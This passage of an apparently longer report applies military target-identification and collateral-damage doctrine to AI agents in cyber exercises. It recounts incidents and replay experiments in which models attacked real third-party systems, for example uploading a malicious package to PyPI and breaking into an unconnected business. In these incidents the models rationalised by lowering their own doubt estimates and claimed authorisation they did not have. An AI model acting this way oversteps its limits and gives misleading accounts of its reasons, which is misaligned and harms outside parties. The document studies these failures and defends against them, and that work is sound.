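Some simple arithmetic supports this. Let p be the probability that the target is in scope, so that 1 − p is the agent's doubt. If the agent acts and the target is in scope, the task gains G. If it acts and the target is out of scope, somebody suffers a loss of L. Doing nothing is worth zero. On average, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

> p > L / (L + G)

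Schmitt and Schauss's inequality simplifies to this one if a strike is as likely to damage the wrong target as the right one, and if destroying the right one always has the desired effect.

The agent can usually find out more before it decides, however. Suppose that a completely reliable check costs c, which includes the time it takes, the attention of whoever answers and anything lost through the delay. An agent that checks will go on to act only if the target is in scope, so checking is worth pG − c on average. Acting without a check is better only if pG − (1 − p)L is greater than pG − c, which simplifies to

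> (1 − p)L < c

The gain G drops out because the agent gets it from a permitted target whether or not it checks first. A valuable target can therefore justify spending more resources on the check, but not skipping it. Article 57 has a similar structure, since its duty to verify depends on what is feasible and has no exception for important targets.

Suppose G = 1, L = 100 and c = 1. This means that attacking a stranger's system does 100 times as much harm as a successful step does good, and the burden of a check equals the benefit of a successful step. The agent's doubt must be below about 0.99% to pass the first test and below 1% to pass the second. The table gives the average result of each choice at various levels of doubt, with a less burdensome check for comparison.

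| Doubt that the target is in scope | Act without checking | Check first, at a cost of 1 | Check first, at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.05 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2% | −1.02 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

With 5% doubt, acting unchecked is by far the worst choice. With 1% doubt, it does as well as the check that uses up the whole value of the step, and both do very slightly worse than stopping. Such a check is never worth making, so an agent with no easier one should give up on the step. But most checks on scope take little effort. Asking the person who runs a test whether a website belongs to it takes a minute or two, in a run that may last more than ten hours. If a check uses up a tenth of the step's value, it beats acting unchecked whenever the doubt is above 0.1%.

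### The 5% answer

In a replay of the PyPI incident, Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at action 81, when Mythos 5 had just encountered the bot protection on PyPI's registration page. They asked the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that its target was real infrastructure belonging to a third party. It answered 5, citing what it took to be a fake certificate chain and a simulated clock. They then reminded the model that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 replied that the 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and that the real figure was 1 to 2% or less.

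Nobody asked the model this during the incident, so the figures show only what it would probably have said then. On the numbers above, 5% fails both tests by a wide margin. In the revised range, 2% clearly fails and 1% is borderline. Between the two answers, the model was told only that its first answer was inconsistent with what it was doing, and it resolved the inconsistency by changing the number.

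When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched in 56% of cases to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Mythos 5 also offered a better defence: registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful act. This has some merit, because L is much lower for opening an account than for publishing malware. If L were 10, 5% doubt would pass both tests. But the account's only purpose was to publish the package, and an agent that judges each preparatory step separately can approve a whole attack piece by piece. The model also promised to abort if it met genuine-looking identity checks, but in the original run a demand for a phone number had not stopped it.

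The 5% figure covered only whether the target was real. The agent should have had more doubt about whether it had permission, because even a simulated package registry may be outside the exercise.

### When the estimates are wrong

The result depends heavily on L, which is also the quantity an agent knows least about. The companies that ran the malicious package were apparently expecting malware, but it might have run on a hospital's computers instead. If L is 10,000, the agent's doubt must be below about 0.01% on both tests, and Mythos 5's revised answer is at least a hundred times too high. If L is 1, as it might be for opening a public web page, the agent needs only to think it more likely than not that it has permission, and a check with a downside of 1 is never worth making. An agent that followed this calculation would therefore not publish the package, but it could do ordinary research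 without constantly asking questions.

The agent's estimate of p may also be wrong. Suppose agents of a certain kind estimate p at 1% but are wrong 10% of the time. The average loss from acting is then 10, ten times the loss from checking. Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was at least this badly calibrated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model its tool outputs in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. That is hard to reconcile with 5%, although it isn't the same as a 79% probability that PyPI was real.

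Testing would not easily fix this. To be reasonably confident that an agent is wrong less than 1% of the time when it claims to be 99% sure, testers would need about 300 such claims without a single error. For 99.9%, they would need about 3,000. An agent's own argument can also give it only limited certainty. If the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and an unsound argument is right half the time, the agent has at least a 2.5% chance of being wrong, however convincing the argument looks. It can get below that only with evidence from outside its own reasoning, such as an entry in the scope or an answer from the scope's owner.

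Small risks also add up. An agent that acts a hundred times with a 1% chance of error each time has about a 63% chance of attacking at least one out-of-scope target, if the errors are independent. A developer running many copies of the agent will quickly reach a hundred such decisions.

Checks can also fail. Suppose a check wrongly clears one out-of-scope target in five but never blocks a permitted one. For an agent with 5% doubt, the check reduces the expected loss by four-fifths, or 4. This is more than the 1 lost by running the check, so checking is better than acting without checking. Stopping is still better, because about 1.04% doubt remains after the check clears the target, which is too much to act on under the first test. A check that wrongly clears only one out-of-scope target in twenty would reduce the doubt to about 0.26%, which is low enough.

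If a check sometimes blocks permitted targets, the agent loses some of its gain, so the calculation must include G again. But with G = 1, a check that wrongly blocks one permitted target in ten reduces the expected gain by at most 0.1. Wrongly clearing a target is the greater danger, and it is most likely when the agent checks its own work. An agent that mistook a genuine certificate for a fake one the first time will probably do so again.

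### Three rules for doubt

An agent's owner could turn this into a rule in several ways. The loosest rule lets the agent act on its best guess. That is fine for opening web pages, but it would have permitted the worst attack in the Opus 4.7 incident. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.7 about the business it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 27% that the system was built for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to them. Its best guess was therefore that it had permission, even though it saw a one in four chance that it was breaking into an unconnected company's system.

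A stricter rule requires a set probability, such as 99%. The US government set a similar standard without a number in 2013, when it required "near certainty" of the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. A 99% rule would have stopped Opus 4.7 even in an exchange where it estimated a 95% chance that it was authorised. An owner could follow Corn and set a different level for each kind of action, with a low one for reading and a very high one for publishing or deleting. The owner should set these levels, because an agent that chooses its own L can lower it to permit whatever action it is considering.

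A fixed probability threshold still relies on the agent's own estimate, which can look like a measurement even when it is a guess. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate from 5% to "1 to 2% or less" in a single reply, which would probably have been enough to satisfy a 98% rule.

The strictest rule is to treat every target as real and out of scope until evidence shows otherwise. It combines the presumption in the revised Law of War Manual with the Iraq card's instruction to ask when in doubt. The agent only has to find out whether it has the permission it needs, without estimating a probability. Its own impression that a system is fake should not be enough evidence.

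Both halves of the rule are necessary. Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, so telling it to treat everything as real would have changed nothing. It needed to presume that the target was out of scope. Treating targets as real does help with agents like Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos 5 believed the situation was in some way fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. In 76% of those runs, it seemed to regard the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies it met were bots or actors.

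Another experiment reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company's name. Without any insertion, the model backed off in 5.5% of reruns. It backed off in every rerun when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that the internet was simulated. But a sentence inserted into a model's own reasoning probably influences it much more than a rule in its instructions, so the strict rule might work less well than these results suggest.

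The strict rule is also easier to follow. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, advises that rules work only if troops can understand, remember and apply them under stress, and that the cards soldiers carry should "avoid qualified language". Agents don't feel stress as soldiers do, but they lose track of instructions over long tasks. A rule with a formula in it also leaves more room for argument than a rule to stop and ask.

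### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, comes closest to the strict rule. It asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply. When a task runs into obstacles, Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and err on the side of caution. This is good advice for an agent at PyPI's registration page, but Mythos 5 did not follow it.

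OpenAI puts more weight on limiting the damage from mistakes. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, advises that the impact of errors "can be reduced by controlling side effects", expressing uncertainty and "staying within bounds". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Controlling side effects lowers L in the derivation, while Anthropic's advice is mainly about not overestimating p. An agent needs to do both, but OpenAI's wording gives it little protection if it has already decided that its surroundings are simulated, since it will then see no real-world side effects to control.

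Neither company relies mainly on fixed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but that models may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic therefore keeps absolute rules for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour and otherwise prefers judgement. That seems right for most of what a model does. But permission to attack a computer is a better candidate for a firm rule, because models in the incidents judged for themselves whether they had it and got it badly wrong, and because a person can nearly always tell them.

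### The cost of the strictest rule

An agent that refuses to attack anything it can't prove is a practice target would be useless in many security tests. When it refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have succeeded. The developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs, and someone who later finds a way around its refusals may discover abilities that nobody measured.

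When Anthropic ran three versions of its cyberattack filter over the incident transcripts, each triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The filters also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Because a single flag is enough to end a session, the filters would have stopped the exercises as well as the attacks.

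A written scope can satisfy the strict rule, so the rule need not be so restrictive. Anthropic's prompts gave each model a target machine, and an agent under the rule could have attacked that machine immediately without considering whether it was real. It would have had to stop and ask only when it turned to something else, such as PyPI or the business with the matching name. Testers can therefore measure an agent's full ability by listing everything it may attack.

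The strict rule makes exercises harder to design. Suppose PyPI really had been simulated and the intended solution was to publish a package there. An agent following the rule would have stopped before publishing unless the scope named PyPI, and naming it would have given away part of the answer. Designers could hide the hint by listing a dozen simulated services when the solution needs only one.

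## Establishing what the target is and who gave permission

An agent that treats every target as out of scope until evidence shows otherwise needs to know which evidence to accept. Soldiers can learn a good deal by examining a target closely, because they judge it mainly by what it is and does. Examining the target helps an agent less, because two servers may be identical except that only one owner has agreed to an attack.

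### How forces identify a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe two activities that feed into PID. In combat identification, troops work out what a detected object is, accurately enough for someone to decide whether to attack it. In friendly force tracking, they find out and report where their own forces are. Tracking prevents some mistakes that recognising vehicles would not, since two armies may drive the same trucks. The duty to identify a target falls on everyone involved in an attack, including the commander, the intelligence analyst and the person operating the weapon.

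One piece of intelligence is rarely enough to identify a target. In a blurred photograph, a missile carrier can look like a large civilian van. If a military radar is transmitting from the same spot, the vehicle is much more likely to be a missile carrier. No photograph shows what is inside a building. An informant may know what the crew intends to do, but may also be lying. Analysts therefore try to combine sources that would go wrong for different reasons, because two informants repeating the same rumour add little more than one would.

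Several sources can also agree because they all missed the same thing. Seeing no civilians, for example, is weak evidence that none are present if they would be out of sight anyway. Before a March 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, local allies gave assurances that no civilians were there, American troops on the ground reported seeing none, and drone video showed none. The strike killed between four and 64 civilians, depending on the count.

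When they have time, military forces watch a place for hours or days to learn its "pattern of life", meaning who comes and goes, and when. For example, if children leave a house for school every morning, it is probably not a barracks.

### A friendly aircraft that did not reply

Air forces have little time to identify an approaching aircraft, so they use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar crew sends a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An enemy would need the code to send a valid reply, so a valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed.

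On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the Tornado, as it began its descent, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

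The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed the procedures for broken IFF only if they had known theirs was broken.

The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of what was flying nearby. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only the ones Iraq was known to have, and an ordinary descent met those criteria. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. If they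 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The only evidence against the Tornado was therefore a loose match and a missing IFF reply. Suppose that IFF fails on one friendly flight in a hundred. Over 10,000 flights, batteries would meet 100 friendly aircraft that did not reply. If the enemy fired fewer than 100 missiles in the same period, most of the objects that did not reply would be friendly. Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C in a similar misidentification and killed its pilot, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

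The agents in the 2026 incidents made the same kind of inference as the Patriot crew. The crew took the object for an enemy because they received no friendly signal, and the agents took their targets to be in scope because they found no prohibition. An agent's rules can instead require a signal that the target is in scope before it attacks. If that signal fails, the agent loses some time. An air defence crew can't adopt the same rule, because an enemy missile will never confirm that it is a legitimate target.

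After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. Similarly, before a run starts, testers could confirm that the agent can read its scope and that a question to the scope's owner gets an answer.

### What an address or a name establishes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require PID for virtual entities, such as websites and computer networks. Planners can identify one by its internet or web address. They should also find the physical location of the machines behind it where feasible, and use combat identification to separate the intended target from protected things around it. This is sound advice, but it mostly establishes which system the planners are looking at. In war, they can then ask whether the enemy uses that system, but an agent needs to know who owns it, and an address is poor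 evidence of ownership.

An internet address specifies where to send data. One hosting company may put hundreds of unrelated websites behind a single address, and a cloud provider may give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers. Separate private networks reuse the same address ranges. A domain name is more specific, but anyone can register an available one, and privacy services often hide the registrant. A website's security certificate usually shows only that whoever obtained the certificate controlled the domain name at the time.

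An agent can accept weak evidence that a target is in scope, as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did. According to Anthropic, the model at one point reasoned that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge and might be random cloud servers. Several hundred actions later, it noticed that all the machines in one cloud network had started at the same time, and inferred that somebody had set them up for the exercise. A company restarting its own servers would have produced the same pattern.

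Evidence of this kind can even come from earlier mistakes. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag) in the user records of the business it attacked. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. An agent could easily take such an account as proof that the business was part of the exercise, even if the account was there only because another agent had already made that mistake.

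A tester could better establish who controls a system by using the same check as companies that issue website certificates. They ask the applicant to publish a random string on the site, which someone without control of it normally can't do. This would rule out a mistyped address or a stranger with a similar name, but a junior employee who can edit the website may still have no authority to approve an attack on it.

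### Why an agent can rarely tell whether a system is real

Soldiers can learn who is in a house by watching it, because families and garrisons behave differently. The people who build a good test environment try to remove any such difference between it and the real internet. An agent would expect to find a login page, a list of customers and a working mail server on the real internet or in a careful imitation. If an observation is about equally likely in both, it should barely change the agent's estimate of which one it is in, and more observations of the same kind won't help much.

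A signature from a genuine certificate authority is better evidence than a website's appearance, because a website is easy to copy and nobody can forge the signature without the authority's private key. The agent still has to interpret what it finds. While on the real internet, the internal research model confirmed that a certificate authority was genuine, but it also took a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds as a sign of simulation because it expected a real connection to be slower.

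Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would have to be. It can be written in terms of odds:

> odds that the system is real, after a sign = odds before × how many times likelier the sign is if the system is real

The starting odds come from the count that Anthropic published in July, before it found the fourth incident. Out of 141,006 runs, six did harm on the real internet, or about 1 in 23,500. The chance that a run reaches real systems is at least this high, since the count leaves out any run in which a model had internet access and nobody noticed. The table shows the probability that the system is real after the agent sees independent signs of different strengths.

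| Independent signs seen | Each sign 2 times likelier if real | Each sign 200 times likelier if real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| One | 0.009% | 0.84% |
| Two | 0.017% | 63% |
| Three | 0.034% | 99.7% |

If an agent sees two signs that are each 200 times more likely on the real internet than in an imitation, the odds that it is on the real internet are 40,000 to 23,500, or about 63%. Signs that strong are hard to find when the imitation is good. If each sign were only twice as likely on the real internet, the agent would need 15 of them to get past 50%.

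The signs also have to be independent. Suppose an agent finds a company's detailed staff page and then a years-old archive of its news. If the designers copied a whole real website into the exercise, they copied both, so the archive adds almost no evidence once the agent has seen the staff page. Multiplying by 200 a second time would then be wrong, and the probability would stay near 0.84%.

1 in 23,500 is arguably the wrong starting probability, because an agent that has left its assigned target and found a working route to what looks like the whole internet is no longer in a typical run. If one in a hundred such agents is on the real internet, a single strong sign raises the probability to about 67%. Nobody has published the true figure, and an agent in the middle of a task has no way to look it up. In its tests, UK AISI deliberately connected the agents to the real internet.

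This makes it harder to say how unreasonable Mythos 5 was. As the previous section mentioned, separate copies of the model judged 79% of its tool outputs to be likely signs of a real system. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the copies would say the same about a good imitation. If they would say it almost as often, the outputs were weak evidence. But Mythos 5 also had to get past a real registry's bot protection and search for a way to pay for a phone number, and few designers would build all that into an exercise. Anthropic also found that the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, so its behaviour can't be defended on the grounds that it looked hard and found nothing.

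Being right about the target most of the time isn't enough. An agent that always assumed it was in a simulation would have avoided this kind of harm in more than 99.99% of runs on Anthropic's July count, but it would still have attacked real organisations in six. If an attack on a real system would do 10,000 times as much harm as a successful step does good, the threshold from the previous section is about 0.01%. The starting probability that the target is real is nearly half of that, and one strong sign raises it to more than 80 times the threshold.

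### What the replays found

Anthropic replayed the incident transcripts with edited evidence and counted how often a model still acted against the real target, to test how much realism and permission each affected its models. The table gives the results for Opus 4.7.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Total that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
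| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A domain record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A banner on the target saying access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 48 replays per condition. If so, the totals for the first two rows differ by one replay. The domain record could hardly have made much difference, though, because Opus 4.7 already believed the business was real. The totals also make the model look somewhat worse than it was, because "only read" includes browsing public pages, which is usually harmless.

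The note may have worked better than the banner because it was more forceful, because it came from the operator while the banner appeared in the output of the system the model was attacking, or both. The experiment can't separate these effects. If the source mattered most, a system's owner can't rely on a warning notice to keep agents out.

Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of cases. It conceded that it had none only after they went on to ask who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system. In one exchange, the model then listed actions it should not have taken, including a request that had probably deleted a real user's account.

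The follow-up question strongly hinted at the answer, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. When the researchers asked the early Opus 4.6 what gave it the authority to act on its targets, it always replied that the exercise did. The wording may not fully explain the different answers, because they came from different models. Still, an agent can answer "who authorised this?" by pointing to the task in general. That answer is harder to give when the question is whether a named person's permission covers this particular system, so an agent's software could require it to answer the more specific question before each consequential action.

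The researchers added realism cues, such as certificate details, to replays of Mythos 5 at two points, once while the model was exploring its connections and once just before it committed to publishing the package. At the later point, the cues raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without them. At the earlier point, it acted in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, whether the added evidence suggested a real system, a fake one or neither. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

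The researchers then added a line to the output saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The researchers also replayed the internal research model's deliberation, showing it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It attacked none of the systems it was shown, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Telling these models that a system was real stopped them from attacking it but didn't lead them to check which targets they were allowed to attack.

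An imitation system could print that line about a live host as easily as a real one, so the line is no better evidence than a good certificate. It probably worked because it was hard to reinterpret. Test designers could have the gateway between an exercise and the outside world add such a line whenever a connection leaves the exercise. They would have to make sure that agents didn't repeat the Patriot crew's mistake by treating a missing line as proof of being inside. A gateway that can recognise an outside connection can usually block it too, which is safer.

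Replays can show what influences a model, because the researchers change one thing and keep everything before it the same. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model would attack in an ordinary run, since each replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already gone wrong, and it may simply be continuing. In the longer replays, another Claude model generates the responses of the systems under attack, and language models grade the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, so the fall from 69% to 23% is better evidence than either number alone. The figures show only how Opus 4.7 responded to these particular cues, not what it believed.

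### Permission that an agent should accept

Before taking a consequential action, an agent should be able to name the person who gave permission, say where the permission is recorded, and show that it covers this system, this kind of action and the present time. That person must control the system or act for whoever does. For most tasks, an entry in a written scope should already contain this information, so the agent would not have to investigate. It would need to go back to the scope's owner only when it found something inconsistent with the entry, such as another company's name on a listed server.

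The grant also has to reach the agent through a channel that its operator set up beforehand, because anyone could have written the text that an agent reads as it works. A file on a practice machine saying that contractors may test every system on the network does not grant permission, and neither would a stranger's email. If a user asks the agent to break into a website, the user's claim to own it is not enough. The agent could sensibly ask for the random string described above.

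Some companies publish policies that invite anyone to look for weaknesses in certain systems, often for a reward. A policy on the company's own website can be valid permission from the company, within the limits it sets. But the agent's own operator must also have assigned it that work. An agent told to attack one practice server shouldn't also test a bank's systems just because the bank invites testers.

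By this standard, the working connection and the matching name that Opus 4.7 relied on are not evidence that the system was in scope, although a matching name is a reason to check who owns the system. The absence of a prohibition is not evidence either, because most systems on the internet have no notice telling strangers to keep out, and the business that Opus 4.7 attacked could not have known that it needed one.

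### When the grant itself is in dispute

Someone else can dispute a person's written permission. Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn broke into the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and set off an alarm. They worked for Coalfire, a company that the state's court administration had hired to test its security. The first deputies to arrive read their paperwork and told them they were "good to go", according to TechSpot's *Iowa hired a cybersecurity firm to do penetration testing*. Then the sheriff arrived and arrested them, on the grounds that the building belonged to the county's taxpayers and the state had no authority over it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that they were charged with burglary and held on $100,000 bail.

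One of the parties' two disagreements was over what the contract allowed. The court administration said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records and not "forced entry into a building", but the Associated Press noted that the contract seemed to include plans to try to break into courthouses. Coalfire said each side had believed they agreed, according to KGLO's *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins*. In *De Mercurio and Wynn Statement on Settlement*, DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain that the client authorised physical tests at five sites and specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours.

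The other question was whether the state could give permission, since the county owned and ran the building. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by state court officials to investigate found the contract ambiguous. The firm thought the state courts could probably manage security in the parts of a courthouse they oversee, but it found their authority unclear beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. Even a contract that stated clearly what the client wanted would not have settled whether the client was entitled to approve it.

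Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement from the men's lawyer (Diaz, 2026).

The same dispute could easily arise over computers. A parent company may approve a test of a subsidiary's servers, or a client may approve an attack on software that a supplier runs for it. People should settle who can give permission before the agent starts. After the arrests, Iowa's chief justice ordered court administrators to consult local officials about security tests and to have a lawyer review every contract. An organisation setting an agent's scope could ask everyone who shares control of a system to agree in writing.

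If someone objects during the agent's work on a system, the agent should stop acting on that system and pass the objection to the scope's owner, even if the agent's paperwork looks valid. The agent is in no position to decide who is right. An objection doesn't prove that the permission was invalid, because staff who haven't been told about a test will naturally object to it.

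## Estimating harm to systems and people outside the target

An agent may have valid permission to attack a server and still harm people who never agreed to anything, because the attack can spread or because strangers depend on the server. Bombs raise the same problem, which US forces address with collateral damage estimation (CDE). In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced the method to five questions that staff must answer before attacking anything:

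1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Is anything protected within range of the weapon's effects, such as civilians, a hospital or a plant that could release toxic chemicals?
3. Could we reduce the harm with a different weapon, or by using this one differently, and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

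Staff who can't answer yes to the first question must stop there.

### From the worst case to a detailed estimate

Staff first draw a boundary around the target at a distance called the collateral effects radius, which allows for both the reach of the weapon's effects and how far off the weapon might land. The area inside is the collateral hazard area. If it contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and staff need no further analysis. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and they move up a level, where they assume a more restricted attack and usually draw a smaller boundary.

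| Level | What staff assume | What a low estimate supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest-reaching conventional weapon in the US inventory | An attack with almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The widest-reaching precision-guided weapon | An attack with precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | One particular warhead | An attack with that warhead or, if it is precision-guided, a less far-reaching one |
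| 4 | A warhead that usually explodes underground or inside the target, near buildings of a certain strength | An attack with that warhead, usually with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | The chosen weapon, and a number of civilians likely to be killed or hurt | An attack within a casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

An isolated target in the desert may pass at level 1 and need no further study. The extra restrictions at higher levels protect civilians but make the mission more likely to fail. Some targets need a level 5 estimate whatever their surroundings, including "dual-use" ones such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town. Staff count everyone inside a dual-use target as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence.

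An agent's owner could copy this order by having the agent first ask what its action could affect at worst. Reading a file in its own workspace would pass immediately, and only actions that could reach other people's systems would need a fuller estimate of harm. Without this quick first check, the agent would either spend most of its time on estimates or learn to fill them in carelessly.

A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the boundary is the distance beyond which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

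Staff can reduce the harm by delaying the fuse, exploding the weapon in the air, choosing its direction of approach, moving the aimpoint or taking account of walls that would shield people. An explosion in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors.

At level 5, staff estimate casualties for each affected building or outdoor area with a simple formula:

> casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

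The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the place is to the explosion. Suppose a house has 3,000 square feet of floor space, half of it inside the hazard area and some of that close to the target, so the factor is 1. A standard table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The estimate is then 6 casualties at night and 1.5 by day, which staff round up to 2. If the same share of the house were affected but the house were only in the outer half of the hazard area, the factor would be 0.25 and the night estimate would also be 1.5, rounded up to 2.

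Staff then compared the result with the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, a number in the rules of engagement. With a cutoff of 5, they could recommend attacking near this house by day but not by night. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff at every hour, the decision went to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated it. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff value in 2018.

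### What the estimate leaves out

The method is cautious in some ways. It uses radii that have been rounded up, and it requires staff to count people near a target as civilians if they don't know whether those people are there willingly. But the calculation assumes that weapons work as designed. It also leaves out people whose presence staff can't predict, such as drivers and pedestrians, and secondary explosions, as when a bomb sets off a hidden store of ammunition.

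A secondary explosion can do far more harm than the weapon. On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers on the second floor. According to Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The officer who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer found that the approving officer would have refused if he had known.

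The Joint Chiefs of Staff also exempted many direct-fire weapons, including aircraft guns of up to 105 mm, reasoning that the danger to bystanders comes from where the rounds land rather than the size of the explosion. Gunships like the one that fired on the Kunduz hospital carry guns of this kind. An agent's owner should be wary of similar exemptions, because even a small file that seems too minor to need an estimate before it is downloaded could contain thousands of people's medical records.

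The Joint Chiefs warned commanders not to treat the results as exact and noted that estimates go out of date. When there is no time for a full analysis, an aircrew or a ground observer can make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs called a "degraded mode" with more risk. An agent in a security test can usually wait for a full analysis, so it rarely needs a quick estimate.

### Distance on a computer network

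In 2015, US forces had no joint method for estimating the side effects of cyber operations. The Joint Chiefs told commands to work with US Cyber Command on a repeatable method, built on the same five questions. They also said that a purely digital effect could count as damage. The 2018 edition of their instruction is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a cyber method.

The 2015 edition explained why a radius on a map is little use for estimating the harm from a cyberattack. Physical distance may matter less than the number of links between two systems or how similar their code is. If two computers on different continents run the same flawed program, an attack that works on one will work on the other. Damage can also spread from one system to the next through networks that soldiers and civilians share.

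In June 2017, Russian military hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to send its users destructive code known as NotPetya. The code spread by itself through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. An estimate of harm limited to the area around the intended victims would have missed almost all of this damage.

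Attackers can limit such effects in the code. The Joint Chiefs mention adjusting an attack's power, code and timing, much as a bomber crew adjusts a fuse. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, infected tens of thousands of other computers, but it was built to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and to stop spreading after a set date. These precautions prevented most of the physical damage it could have done elsewhere, but the owners of the other computers still had to find and remove it.

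Whether an attack can spread makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose it first reaches N systems, and each affected system leads on average to r more. If r is below 1, the expected total is

> N ÷ (1 − r)

With N = 15 and r = 0.5, the total is 30. If r is 1 or more, the formula gives no upper limit, and the damage may continue until someone stops it or the attack runs out of vulnerable systems. An agent therefore needs upper limits on both N and r before it can say how much harm an action could do.

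### The PyPI upload as an estimate

Claude Mythos 5 could have worked through the same five questions before it published its malicious package. The first should have stopped it, since nobody had put PyPI in scope. But suppose it had somehow concluded that PyPI was in scope, and suppose the fictional company's machines were legitimate targets.

The model would next have had to determine who else could install the package. PyPI is public, so anyone could. Security companies' scanners install new packages automatically. Most other computers install a package only when a person or another program requests it by name, so a brand-new package is less dangerous than a malicious update to a popular one.

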